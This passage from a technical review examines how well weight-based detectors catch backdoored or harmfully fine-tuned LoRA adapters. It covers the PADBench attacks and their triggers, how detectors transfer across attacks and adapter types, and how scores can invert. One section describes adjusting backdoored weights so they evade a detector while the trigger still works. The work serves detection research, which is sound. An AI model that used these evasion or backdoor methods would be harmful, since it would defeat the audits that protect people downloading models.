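Weight changes from different harmful objectives might share a pattern even if they point in different directions. Gupta proposes that harmful fine-tuning concentrates its effect in a few directions, while benign fine-tuning of the same overall size spreads it over many. If so, a test for concentration would need no examples of harmful models.

Under the argument's assumptions, the weight change is a sum, ΔW = N + S, where N is random noise with independent entries of variance σ² and S is a structured signal of rank r. When ΔW is a p × q matrix with q ≤ p, the test uses the eigenvalues of ΔWᵀΔW/p, which are the squared singular values of ΔW divided by p. Noise alone produces a continuous band of eigenvalues with an upper edge at σ²(1 + √γ)², where γ = q/p.

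Let βᵢ be the i-th singular value of S. The strength of that direction relative to the noise is θᵢ = βᵢ²/(pσ²). A standard result in random-matrix theory says that a direction produces an eigenvalue above the noise band only if θᵢ exceeds √γ. Gupta holds the total strength τ = θ₁ + … + θᵣ fixed, which amounts to fixing the signal's energy, the sum of its squared entries. If the signal spreads this total evenly, each direction has a strength of τ/r, so it is visible only when

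r < τ/√γ.

For a square matrix, γ is 1, so with τ = 4 the critical rank is 4/√1 = 4. The formula for the largest eigenvalue, σ²(1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ) above the threshold, gives the following values in units of σ².

| Rank of the signal | Strength per direction | Largest eigenvalue | Edge of the noise band | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.25 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 4.50 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4.08 | 4 | Yes |
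| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | No |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | No |

The even spread matters. A signal of rank 8 would still be visible if one of its directions had a strength above 1.

The theorem shows that the test can separate concentrated signals from diffuse ones, but not that harmful signals are concentrated or that benign ones are diffuse. Gupta acknowledges this and says the whole approach depends on a measurement nobody has made, the rank of benign updates at matched energy. The supporting evidence includes the finding that a rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. But this shows only that a concentrated update can cause it, and an unrestricted fine-tune might cause it through a more diffuse update. People can also train rank-1 adapters for harmless purposes.

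The assumption about benign fine-tuning is harder to meet than the example suggests. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a signal with τ = 4 has about a thousandth of the noise's energy. If a benign fine-tune put a tenth of its energy into structured changes, τ would be about 455, and the fine-tune would have to spread those changes evenly over at least 455 directions to avoid detection. Basu's adapters had low stable ranks after both DPO and ordinary training. If full fine-tuning produces similarly low stable ranks, the test would flag benign models too.

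The noise model is also doubtful because it assumes independent entries, whereas the updates that Ruscio and Thompson measured were concentrated in certain input directions even after benign training. This concentration could produce a visible eigenvalue whether or not the training was harmful. Gupta suggests calibrating the test by shuffling the entries of ΔW, but shuffling destroys this benign structure along with any harmful structure. A matched benign control would help, but someone inspecting a downloaded model rarely has one.

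The noise model does not work for LoRA updates. In a rank-8 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, at least 4,088 singular values are exactly zero, so there is no noise band to compare a signal against. Shuffling the entries to create a noise baseline doesn't help either. If the total energy is E, the largest squared singular value is at least E/8, while noise with the same energy has an upper edge at about E/1,024. Every rank-8 adapter would exceed that edge by a factor of at least about 128, whatever its training data, so Gupta restricts the test to full fine-tuning.

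A detector could still use the shape features to test whether harmful adapters concentrate their strength in fewer of the eight available directions. But Gupta's threshold no longer applies, and Lelle's backdoored adapters were not noticeably more concentrated than clean ones.

### Families of objectives

The evidence for and against a shared signature is consistent if harmful objectives form families. Objectives in the same family may share a direction that other families lack. In the Qwen and Olmo models, bad medical advice and bad financial advice seem to belong to one family, but insecure code does not belong to it. The safety corrections of Arazzi and colleagues are not part of this comparison because they trained their unsafe adapters on ordinary professional data.

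Orgad and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of a division between families. They studied both emergent misalignment and direct compliance with harmful requests. Zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights greatly reduced its ability to produce harmful answers, even after the researchers had disabled its refusals. Zeroing weights chosen using requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The weights behind different kinds of harmful request overlapped substantially with one another but hardly at all with those behind a trivia task. Yet zeroing the weights for harmful compliance did not reduce emergent misalignment, so the two alterations depend on different parts of the model even though both lead to harmful answers.

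Descriptions of the harm are therefore a poor guide to which objectives belong together. The misalignment direction for "bad medical advice" changes considerably when the advice takes the form of code, even though the description still fits. Someone choosing training examples for a detector would need to measure which objectives form families, separately for each base model. The measurements would need to use weight changes and include benign controls, since most current evidence for families comes from activations.

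Suppose each family of objectives has its own version of the common shift in the earlier Gaussian example. A detector trained on one objective then has an AUC of 0.93 within that objective's family and 0.5 outside it. Training it on one objective from each of two families, weighted equally, gives an AUC of 0.86 on new objectives from either family. With four objectives from each family, the AUC rises to 0.91 because the directions specific to single objectives have less weight relative to those common to a family.

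## Tests on attacks the detector was not trained on

The most direct measurements of transfer all concern backdoored adapters, and most use one public collection, PADBench. Sun and colleagues built it to train and test PEFTGuard, their neural-network detector. It contains 13,300 adapters, 7,400 backdoored and 5,900 benign.

More than half of the backdoored adapters in the collection (4,150) carry the same attack, though they differ in base model, rank or adapter type. Most tests of transfer between attacks use only 1,250 of the adapters, all of rank 256 and all for Llama-2-7B. Of these, 250 are benign, and there are 250 for each of four attacks.

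### The attacks in PADBench

The 1,250 adapters learned to classify news items from the AG News dataset as World, Sports, Business or Tech. All four attacks make the adapter answer "World" whenever the trigger is present. Sun and colleagues applied the same four attacks to IMDB film reviews, where the forced answer is "positive". Two further attacks, Alpaca and Hard, are named after datasets of general instructions and make the model produce toxic text. The table's sample sentences for Syntactic and StyleBkd are invented.

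| Attack | Trigger | Forced output |
|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | A rare string such as "cf" or "mb" at a random position | "World" or "positive" |
| InsertSent | A fixed sentence: "I watched this 3D movie with my friends last Friday." | "World" or "positive" |
| Syntactic | A sentence structure with an opening clause: "When the talks ended, the ministers went home." | "World" or "positive" |
| StyleBkd | Biblical style: "And it came to pass that the ministers departed." | "World" or "positive" |
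| Alpaca | The word "SolidGoldMagikarp" | Toxic text |
| Hard | A sentence containing the words "Manchester United" | Toxic text |

PADBench also includes a version of InsertSent for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Its trigger is "no cross, no crown" and the forced answer is "idiot". The remaining adapters are for an image classifier and a model that answers questions about pictures.

Every attack poisoned 5% of the training examples, which was enough for the AG News backdoors to work on 93% to 99% of triggered items. On items without the trigger, the backdoored adapters classified news about as accurately as the benign ones (94%), so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed them.

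### Raw weights or spectral features

PEFTGuard multiplies out the weight changes and keeps every entry. For Llama-2-7B, it stacks the query and value changes from all 32 layers into a block of 64 × 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, just over a billion. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the matrices, shrinks this block. Fully connected layers then classify the result as benign or backdoored.

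When Sun and colleagues replaced PEFTGuard's filters with a layer that averages entries, accuracy on AG News adapters fell from 98% to 50%, and AUC from 0.996 to 0.742. A layer that takes the largest entry instead reached 89% accuracy and an AUC of 0.903. PEFTGuard therefore seems to rely on fine detail in the weights that averaging destroys.

Pitzalis and colleagues suspected that such detail is often specific to one attack or trigger, and they designed their detector, Z-PEFT, to leave it out. It uses only singular values, but computes them separately for each attention head. The rows of a query or value matrix divide into blocks, one per head, and each of the 32 heads in a Llama-2-7B layer has 128 rows. If Bₕ is the part of B that produces the rows for head h, the change to that head is

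ΔWₕ = BₕA.

Z-PEFT keeps the eight largest singular values of each ΔWₕ and adds eight summary statistics: their sum, the sum of their squares, the Frobenius norm, stable rank, entropy, effective rank, concentration and kurtosis. It does this for the query change, the value change and their sum. An adapter for Llama-2-7B therefore has 16 × 3 × 32 × 32 = 49,152 features, which a logistic regression turns into a score. The experiments with several AG News attacks used 850 training adapters, far fewer than the number of features, so this detector is also underspecified.

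Z-PEFT needs far fewer computing resources to train. The raw weight changes of those 850 adapters would fill about 3.3 terabytes of memory, while the spectral features take 164 megabytes. Computing the features and fitting the classifier took 31 minutes.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

Sun and colleagues trained a separate PEFTGuard detector on each of the four AG News attacks and tested each detector on all four. Each column of the table shows results for one training attack, and each cell gives accuracy and AUC.

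| Tested on | Trained on InsertSent | Trained on RIPPLES | Trained on Syntactic | Trained on StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 98% / 0.996 | 50% / 0.670 | 61% / 0.845 | 50% / 0.718 |
| RIPPLES | 54% / 0.851 | 100% / 1.000 | 57% / 0.828 | 50% / 0.795 |
| Syntactic | 54% / 0.892 | 50% / 0.722 | 99% / 0.998 | 50% / 0.849 |
| StyleBkd | 64% / 0.965 | 50% / 0.662 | 95% / 0.986 | 100% / 1.000 |

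Accuracy is at least 98% on the training attack and between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 tests on other attacks. Half of the test adapters are benign. They come from the same pool for all four attacks, and the detectors classify them almost perfectly. An accuracy of 50% therefore means that PEFTGuard missed essentially every adapter with the new backdoor, and 64% means that it caught about three in ten.

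The AUCs are much better, ranging from 0.66 to 0.99, because most backdoored adapters scored above benign ones but below a threshold that suited the training attack. With only about 50 test adapters of each kind, an AUC of 0.85 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08, so small differences between cells could be due to chance.

The detector transferred well only from Syntactic to StyleBkd, with an accuracy of 95%. Both attacks rewrite the text instead of inserting something into it, but this similarity is at best part of the explanation. Training on StyleBkd and testing on Syntactic gave an accuracy of only 50%, while training on InsertSent, which only adds a sentence, also gave a high AUC on StyleBkd (0.965).

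Z-PEFT had the following AUCs in the same experiment, again with one training attack per column.

| Tested on | Trained on InsertSent | Trained on RIPPLES | Trained on Syntactic | Trained on StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.880 | 0.952 |
| RIPPLES | 0.829 | 0.998 | 0.601 | 0.872 |
| Syntactic | 0.917 | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| StyleBkd | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.959 | 1.000 |

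On attacks not seen in training, Z-PEFT had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for PEFTGuard. When comparing the two detectors, Pitzalis and colleagues mistakenly paired Z-PEFT's result for training on one attack and testing on another with PEFTGuard's result for the reverse. With the cases matched correctly, Z-PEFT is still ahead in eight of 12, the same number they report.

Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard succeed on different pairs of attacks. When trained on StyleBkd and tested on Syntactic, Z-PEFT has an AUC of 0.996 and PEFTGuard has 0.849. Training on Syntactic and testing on RIPPLES gives 0.601 for Z-PEFT and 0.828 for PEFTGuard. Across the 12 pairs, the correlation between the two detectors' AUCs is only about 0.1. Whether a detector transfers from one attack to another therefore depends heavily on the features it uses, so a failure by one detector doesn't show that two attacks have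 nothing in common in the weights.

### Training on several attacks

A detector trained on several attacks is less likely to rely on features specific to one of them. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on three AG News attacks and tested it on the fourth, with two changes to the training.

The first was contrastive learning, which trains the network to give adapters with the same label similar internal representations. If z is the representation of one adapter, the standard loss for it is

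−(1/|P|) Σₚ log[ exp(z·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(z·zₐ/τ) ],

where p runs over the set P of other adapters in the batch with the same label, a runs over all other adapters in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. The loss falls when z moves towards adapters with its own label and away from the rest. Because RIPPLES and StyleBkd adapters are both labelled "backdoored", the network has to find something that they share.

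The other change was model fusion. Sun and colleagues trained three networks on the same data and averaged their parameters to make one network. With both changes, accuracy on the held-out attack was between 90% and 95%. They then tried weaker versions, using Syntactic as the held-out attack:

| Training attacks | Contrastive learning | Networks averaged | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent, RIPPLES | Yes | 3 | 50% | 0.815 |
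| RIPPLES, StyleBkd | Yes | 3 | 57% | 0.971 |
| InsertSent, StyleBkd | Yes | 3 | 59% | 0.973 |
| All three | Yes | None | 68% | 0.972 |
| All three | No | 3 | 74% | 0.936 |
| All three | Yes | 2 | 85% | 0.988 |
| All three | Yes | 3 | 91% | 0.993 |

The ranking was already good with two training attacks, as long as StyleBkd was one of them. Most of the later improvement came from more scores falling on the right side of the threshold. If Sun and colleagues chose to average three networks because of these results, the 91% is somewhat optimistic, since the choice would have depended on the attack that was supposed to be unknown. For three of the four training combinations, the method's accuracy on familiar attacks was between 93% and 95%, lower than that of the detectors trained on a single attack.

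Pitzalis and colleagues trained one version of Z-PEFT on three AG News attacks and another on a mixed collection that also included film reviews, question answering, toxic text, several adapter types and many ranks. The table gives each version's AUC on the held-out attack.

| Held-out attack | Z-PEFT, average of single attacks | Z-PEFT, best single attack | Z-PEFT, three attacks | Z-PEFT, mixed collection | PEFTGuard, contrastive and fused |
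|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.912 | 0.952 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.922 |
| RIPPLES | 0.767 | 0.872 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Syntactic | 0.896 | 0.996 | 0.910 | 0.878 | 0.993 |
| StyleBkd | 0.912 | 0.959 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.989 |

On average, training Z-PEFT on three attacks was no better than training it on the best single attack, but nobody would know in advance which attack is best. Compared with the average single attack, training on three raised the AUC on all four held-out attacks, most of all on RIPPLES. Adding attacks could also lower the AUC. Training on StyleBkd alone gave an AUC of 0.996 on Syntactic, which fell to 0.910 when other attacks were added and to 0.878 with the mixed collection. We would expect this from the earlier example of families of objectives if Syntactic and StyleBkd belong to one family, at least for Z-PEFT's features.

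Each feature's contribution also varied between attacks. Pitzalis and colleagues calculated how far each feature moved an adapter's score from the average. Concentration, kurtosis, entropy and the two rank measures had the largest effects overall, but the scores of RIPPLES adapters depended mainly on concentration and kurtosis. Norms generally had smaller effects, which is reassuring because an adapter's norm grows the longer it is trained. No single layer or head had a dominant effect on the scores.

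Pitzalis and colleagues report that Z-PEFT beat PEFTGuard on every held-out attack, with an average AUC of 0.94 against 0.84. However, they stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours, which was almost three passes through the data. Sun and colleagues trained a version of PEFTGuard with contrastive learning and fusion, and it averaged 0.96. The two groups may have split the adapters differently, so the small gap between 0.94 and 0.96 doesn't show which detector is better, but Z-PEFT clearly takes less compute.

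Z-PEFT's accuracy of 89% to 97% on held-out attacks is not comparable with PEFTGuard's 90% to 95%, because Z-PEFT sets its threshold using the known number of backdoored adapters in the test set. If the scores follow the earlier Gaussian model with equal spread, an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 means the detector would catch between a third and four-fifths of the backdoored adapters at a false-positive rate of 1%.

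### The retest of the single-layer detector

Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the five-number detector from the first paper by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which had classified 97 of 100 adapters correctly in its original test. On AG News attacks it was not trained on, its average AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

The detector also failed on attacks it was trained on, so its failure on other attacks is weak evidence about whether detection would transfer. When it was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUC was 0.45 for RIPPLES, 0.41 for Syntactic and 0.64 for StyleBkd. The choice of training attack hardly mattered. On StyleBkd, the AUC was 0.60 after training on RIPPLES and 0.62 after training on Syntactic.

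The test conditions were very different from those the detector was designed for. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used rank-16 adapters trained at layer 21 of Llama-3.2-3B, and summed the changes to four attention matrices. The AG News adapters have rank 256 and change only the query and value matrices, but in all 32 layers of a different model. A detector applied only to layer 21 covers 1/32 of the changed matrices. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had also warned that a backdoor blends into ordinary fine-tuning noise above rank 16. Their later measurements at rank 32 did not support this, but they tested no rank close to 256.

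The retest does show that a near-perfect score on one collection can disappear on another, even after retraining. However, 50% is not the right baseline for its accuracy figures, because the test set must have had unequal numbers of benign and backdoored adapters. With InsertSent held out, the single-layer detector had an accuracy of 62% and an AUC of only 0.37, a combination that is impossible with equal groups under the rule that Pitzalis and colleagues used for thresholds.

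### Weights adjusted to escape detection

An attacker can also alter an adapter with a familiar backdoor until the detector no longer flags it. PADBench is public, so Sun and colleagues assumed an attacker who trains a copy of PEFTGuard on the same data and adjusts a backdoored adapter's weights to evade the copy, hoping to evade the original too. They tested this on backdoored film-review adapters. Before the adjustment, PEFTGuard flagged all of them, and the trigger worked 99.9% of the time.

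Adjustments guided by the copy sometimes fooled the detector, but random noise never did. With the mildest setting of one method, 34% of the adapters escaped detection, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews, and the trigger still worked 94% of the time. With a stronger setting of another method, 65% escaped detection, again with no loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews, and the trigger worked 79% of the time.

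Sun and colleagues conclude that evasion has considerable drawbacks for the attacker. This holds for the strongest settings, which sometimes ruined the adapter, but not for the milder ones. The 79% is also an average over adapters that varied widely, so an attacker could make several, check each against the copy, and upload one that evades detection and still works.

### A new trigger is not a new objective

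The four AG News attacks use different triggers but share the same objective (making the model answer "World"), legitimate task and benign adapters. Transfer between them therefore measures how well a detector works on a new trigger, and is much weaker evidence of how well it works on a new objective.

The shared output could make transfer easier, since the weight change can partly reflect the attacker's chosen output, as it did in the "HACKED" adapters. PEFTGuard takes every entry of the weight change as input, so it could learn to recognise changes that promote "World" and then flag any AG News attack. That rule would be useless against a backdoor that made the model answer "Sports". Z-PEFT cannot learn the rule directly, since singular values don't show which output a change promotes, but it could still learn which heads change most when an adapter learns to answer "World".

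The held-out test on Alpaca comes closest to testing a different kind of harm, because its backdoor produces toxic text instead of a wrong label. Z-PEFT's AUC was 0.635, by far its worst result on a held-out attack in the mixed collection. Under the Gaussian model, a detector with that AUC would catch about 3% of the backdoored adapters at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the training set included Alpaca adapters, the AUC on new ones was 1.000, so the attack is not inherently hard to detect.

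Even this test did not involve a new objective, because the training set still contained adapters with the Hard attack, which also produces toxic text. If Z-PEFT had learned a general signature of training towards toxic output, it should have done better on Alpaca. Pitzalis and colleagues attribute the failure to the different style of attack, a single strange word instead of a sentence about a football club. The benign adapters may also have contributed. Those in the AG News tests were of a familiar kind, but Alpaca's were trained on its own data. If Pitzalis and colleagues held these out too, both the benign and the attacked adapters were unfamiliar to the detector.

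The result is still worrying for transfer across objectives. The detector did badly on a new attack even though the objective was familiar, and a new objective would presumably leave the training and test adapters with even less in common.

Lelle trained three more adapters to classify attacks on a language model as harmless, changing only the trigger, from the citation of an internet standard to "system override authorized by admin token A7X". Lelle tested these adapters only with a detector that runs the model with a set of test prefixes and checks whether any of them changes its answers unusually often, not with the weight-based detector. When no test prefix resembled the new trigger, the three backdoored adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean one scored 0.029. Running the model therefore does not easily solve the problem of unfamiliar triggers.

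A clean test of a new backdoor objective would change only the forced output, for example from "World" to "Sports", and keep the same dataset and trigger. PADBench has no such pair, because every attack on a given dataset forces the same kind of output. The nearest substitute would be to train a detector on InsertSent for AG News and test it on InsertSent for film reviews or SQuAD, where the forced outputs are "positive" and "idiot" respectively. The legitimate task would also change, but each dataset has 250 benign adapters to compare against. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues report this test.

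PADBench also contains no harmful adapters that work without a trigger, so these AUCs don't indicate whether a detector trained on it would flag a model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests or one with emergent misalignment.

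## Tests on training methods the detector was not trained on

Detectors tested on a new trigger usually still ranked the backdoored adapters above the benign ones, even when the backdoored adapters scored too low to be flagged. Detectors did worse in three tests with a new training method or adapter type, each of which produced a reversed ranking, with benign adapters above backdoored ones.

| Detector | Altered adapters in training | Altered adapters in the test | AUC |
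|---|---|---|---|
| Paul's | DPO on inverted preferences | Injected steering vectors | 0.00 |
| PEFTGuard | LoRA | AdaLoRA | 0.000 |
| Z-PEFT | LoRA, QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA | AdaLoRA | 0.263 |

### New ranks and adapter types

AdaLoRA was the exception among the adapter types. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on LoRA adapters and tested it on the other four types in PADBench. Pitzalis and colleagues left out one type at a time and trained Z-PEFT on the rest.

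| Type tested | AUC of PEFTGuard, trained on LoRA | AUC of Z-PEFT, trained on the other types |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1.000 (familiar) | 0.996 |
| QLoRA | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| LoRA+ | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DoRA | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.000 | 0.263 |

PEFTGuard's accuracy on QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA was at least 99%, so its threshold transferred as well as its ranking. But PADBench includes these types only for Llama-2-7B and the Hard attack, which uses the Manchester United trigger, so both detectors had seen the same attack in training.

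Both detectors also worked well on adapter ranks they were not trained on. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on rank-256 adapters and tested it on eight other ranks from 8 to 2,048. Its AUC was at least 0.995 on every rank, and its lowest accuracy was 96%, at rank 2,048. Z-PEFT had an AUC of at least 0.98 on every held-out rank except 2,048, where its AUC was 0.96. Z-PEFT may have done well partly because it examines one attention head at a time. A head has 128 rows, so its weight change has at most 128 nonzero singular values, and Z-PEFT's inputs differ less between ranks of 128 and above than the ranks themselves do. This can't explain the good results at ranks 8 to 64.

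The adapters of Lelle, whose rank-16 threshold failed at ranks 8 and 32, show what a change of rank can do to a single feature. The feature, a measure of how much the norm varies between matrices, had these ranges (in units of 10⁻⁵):

| Rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75 to 8.13 | 8.29 to 8.55 |
| 16 | 10.24 to 10.52 | 10.62 to 11.19 |
| 32 | 12.55 to 12.81 | 13.04 to 13.43 |

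Doubling the rank raises the feature far more than the backdoor does. The AUC is 1.00 within each rank, but it would fall to 0.67 in a collection with equal numbers of clean and poisoned adapters at each rank, because every clean adapter of a higher rank scores above every poisoned one of a lower rank. Separate thresholds for each rank solve this problem because a change of rank moves both groups in the same direction here, but they would not solve an inversion.

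### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose a detector uses only effective rank, roughly the number of directions in a weight change. In its training set, benign adapters have an effective rank of 5 and harmful ones 6.5. Logistic regression learns a score that rises with effective rank and crosses 0.5 at 5.75, halfway between the two. The table applies this rule to these adapters and to three kinds the detector was not trained on. All the numbers are invented.

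| Adapter | Effective rank | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, familiar method | 5 | 0.05 |
| Harmful, familiar method | 6.5 | 0.95 |
| Harmful, injected vector | 1 | below 0.00000001 |
| Benign, adaptive rank | 4 | 0.0009 |
| Harmful, adaptive rank | 3 | 0.00002 |

The adapter with the injected vector changes each matrix in a single direction, so its effective rank is 1, the lowest possible value. No benign adapter in the training set resembles it, but it gets the lowest suspicion score because the rule only measures how far an adapter lies towards the harmful side. If the test compares such adapters with benign ones like those in the training set, the AUC is 0.

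The last two rows show another way to get the same AUC. The benign and harmful adapters both come from a method the detector was not trained on, and with that method harmful training lowers the effective rank instead of raising it. The detector therefore scores harmful adapters below benign ones. Both score below the threshold, so it flags neither, and its accuracy is 50% when the two groups are the same size.

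The result also depends on the harmful adapters in the training set. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that their poisoned adapters had lower entropy, and therefore lower effective rank, than benign ones. A detector that relied on this difference would give the injected adapter the highest suspicion score.

### What could explain the AdaLoRA results

AdaLoRA writes the weight change as PΛQ, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of strengths, and adjusts the number of directions in each matrix during training according to their importance. Sun and colleagues suggest that this produces a different backdoor pattern from fixed-rank LoRA, but they did not test this. PEFTGuard's scores match the last two rows of the invented example. Its accuracy on AdaLoRA was 50% and its AUC 0.000 in all three training runs, which is possible only if every adapter fell on the same side of the threshold. The detector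 therefore either missed every backdoor or flagged every benign adapter, but Sun and colleagues don't report which.

An unusual spectrum alone does not explain Z-PEFT's inversion. The test compared backdoored and benign adapters that were both trained with AdaLoRA. If AdaLoRA had shifted the features of both groups by the same amount, a linear detector's scores would all have moved together and the AUC would not have changed. The backdoor itself must have lowered the score, which corresponds to a negative cosine in the earlier Gaussian model. Under that model, an AUC of 0.263 means that backdoored adapters scored about 0.9 standard deviations below benign ones. The accuracy was 28.8%. If the test used all 500 AdaLoRA adapters in PADBench, Z-PEFT flagged 250 of them, of which 72 were backdoored and 178 were benign.

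Pitzalis and colleagues attribute the failure to the spectral characteristics that adaptive rank produces. Their evidence comes from a version of Z-PEFT whose training set included AdaLoRA adapters. Stable rank contributed more than any other feature to that version's scores for AdaLoRA adapters. For one backdoored adapter, it multiplied the predicted odds of a backdoor by about 126. This suggests that a backdoor changes how concentrated an AdaLoRA update is. It doesn't show that stable rank caused the failure in the version trained without AdaLoRA, and Pitzalis and colleagues warn against reading their feature analysis causally. Comparing the stable ranks of benign and backdoored adapters under LoRA and AdaLoRA would test the explanation more directly, but neither group reports them.

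The AdaLoRA backdoors were also weak, with the trigger producing toxic text only 11.2% of the time, compared with 64.4% for LoRA+ at the same rank of 8. This doesn't readily explain an AUC near 0, because a weak backdoor might be hard to detect, which would normally bring the AUC close to 0.5. PEFTGuard also had an AUC of 1.000 when Sun and colleagues trained it on AdaLoRA adapters, so the weights of backdoored and benign adapters differ consistently. Rank 8 isn't the cause either, since PEFTGuard transferred perfectly to both LoRA and LoRA+ at that rank.

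Both detectors were tested on the same collection of AdaLoRA adapters, with one base model and one attack, so the two inversions are not independent evidence. Anything unusual in how Sun and colleagues trained those adapters would affect both results.

### Which adapters Paul's test compares

Paul trained a detector on benign and DPO adapters and applied it to adapters with injected steering vectors. An AUC compares two groups, and Paul does not make clear which group the steered adapters were compared with. Paul reports that every steered adapter scored lower than every DPO adapter, but the detector could still have flagged the steered ones. In another analysis, Paul's benign adapters scored near 0.001 and the DPO adapters near 0.999. With scores like these, a steered adapter at 0.9 would be below all the DPO adapters and still far above a threshold of 0.5.

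Other details suggest that the comparison group was benign. Paul plots true-positive rate against false-positive rate, and calculating a false-positive rate requires benign adapters. The number of usable bootstrap resamples also fits a benign group. Paul drew 1,000 random resamples of the test adapters to get a confidence interval, and 972 were apparently usable. A resample is unusable if it contains only one group, since there is then nothing to rank. With six steered and three benign adapters, about 974 resamples should be usable, compared with at least 993 with six steered and four or more DPO adapters. A 30% test split of Paul's ten benign adapters would also hold out three.

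If this reading is right, the detector scored the benign adapter higher in all 18 pairs of a steered and a benign adapter. Any threshold low enough to catch one steered adapter would also have flagged all three benign ones, so the detector did fail on these adapters. Paul doesn't report the individual scores needed to check this.

The eighteen pairs are weaker evidence than they seem because the six steered adapters were probably not independent. If scores were random and independent, all six would fall below the three others only once in 84 tries. But the six all targeted refusal and differed in injection strength. If they used one set of vectors, only their size features differed. Treated as a single case, they would fall below the three others by chance one time in four. Paul found the same inversion for the four adapters steered towards sycophancy. If those count as a second independent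 case, the probability of getting both results by chance is one in ten.

### Why the steered adapters might have scored so low

Paul's explanation is that DPO gradually builds up a weight change in many directions, while injection produces one that is effectively rank-one. On this account, the detector learned the signature of gradual training and so rated the injected adapters as safe. But the benign adapters were also trained gradually, so the explanation works only if they fall between the DPO adapters and the injected ones, as in the effective-rank example.

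Nikolich and colleagues' results give some support to this, since their DPO adapters had a higher effective rank than their SFT adapters. But Paul doesn't report the groups' effective ranks in the main experiment, and in an earlier trial the DPO and benign averages were close after 600 steps. The direction features also had much larger coefficients than the shape features, and they don't readily explain the inversion. If the detector treated adapters as suspicious when their singular vectors differed from the benign average, it should have treated an injected adapter, whose vectors come from a quite different procedure, as suspicious too.

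The size of the weight change is another possible cause. Unlike an effective rank or a cosine, a norm has no upper limit, so a strong enough injection could make the norm dominate the score even if its coefficient were small. In Nikolich and colleagues' experiment, DPO adapters had much smaller norms than SFT adapters, though they were also trained with a lower learning rate and less data. A detector that learned to associate small norms with DPO would rate a very large weight change as very safe. Paul has published the adapters' spectral features, so other researchers could check how much each kind of feature contributed.

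### Models that could not write

The steered adapters may also have been poor examples of harmful adapters, because they all left the model unable to produce coherent text at every strength Paul tried. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, rated 99.4% of the models' responses to harmful requests as unsafe, but GPT-4o rated none of the 300 responses it checked as harmful. The models were repeating tokens, which Llama Guard had misclassified as unsafe content.

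Anyone who ran a model with one of these adapters once would see that it was broken, so a detector that gives the adapters a low score has not missed a working attack. Paul acknowledges that the inversion may come from a faulty injection procedure rather than a general difference between DPO and other methods.

Steering can change a model's behaviour without breaking the model. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) examines cases where models fine-tuned on scattered facts acted on conclusions that the training data never stated. In many of these cases, LoRA had in effect learned to add a constant steering vector to the activations, and training such a vector directly changed behaviour in the same way. A conventionally trained adapter can therefore act much like a steering vector, so it is doubtful that the two approaches must leave opposite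 traces in the weights.

A better test would start with steered adapters that change the model's behaviour as intended without damaging its writing. It would also need a benign control, such as adapters with an injected vector for politeness. If the politeness adapters scored as low as the refusal adapters, the detector would be responding to the injection rather than the harm.

### Why reversing the scores is not a remedy

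Paul points out that an AUC of 0.00 means perfect separation with the labels reversed. Subtracting every score from 1 would raise the AUC to 1.00, but it would also lower the detector's AUC on DPO adapters from 1.00 to 0.00. If half the harmful adapters in a repository came from DPO and half from injection, the overall AUC would be 0.5 with or without the change.

The user would need to know which method produced each adapter, and the weights don't come with a reliable label for that. Adapter type is easier to find, since the configuration file normally lists it. But an attacker can disguise an AdaLoRA adapter as an ordinary LoRA one by storing the product of P and Λ as B, and Q as A. The uploaded file then changes the model in exactly the same way as the original adapter.

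Even when the training method is known, the user needs labelled examples to find out that the scores are inverted, as in the Gaussian model, and can add those examples to the training set. With AdaLoRA adapters in the training set, PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT both had an AUC of 1.000 on new ones. Paul's classifier separated benign from refusal-steered adapters perfectly once its training set included both. In all three cases, the features contained the necessary information, but the detectors didn't learn to use it from their original training sets.

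Reported results can hide this problem. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues note that the informative direction of a feature can flip between base models, so they report the larger of AUC and 1 minus AUC when comparing single features. This is reasonable for checking whether a feature carries any information, because they have labels. But if the same rule were used to test a detector on an unknown method, an AUC of 0, which is a complete failure, would be reported as a perfect 1.

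### What the tests say about a DPO-trained detector

Paul concludes that a detector trained on DPO adapters "can only be relied upon to flag DPO trained adapters", and suggests a separate classifier for each known method. This is sound advice against trusting the detector on untested methods, but claiming that it would fail on every other method goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from one injection procedure that broke the models. Paul says it is unknown whether working alternatives, such as the preference-training methods KTO and ORPO, would also cause an inversion. Nikolich and colleagues likewise leave KTO's effect on the weights to future work.

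*Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a design that could help to answer this. It investigates why the two methods produce updates with different effective ranks by moving from one to the other in steps:

- supervised training on reference answers
- training on the model's own correct answers
- the same, but with the average reward for each prompt subtracted, so that training also pushes down below-average answers
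- GRPO, in which the model keeps generating new answers during training

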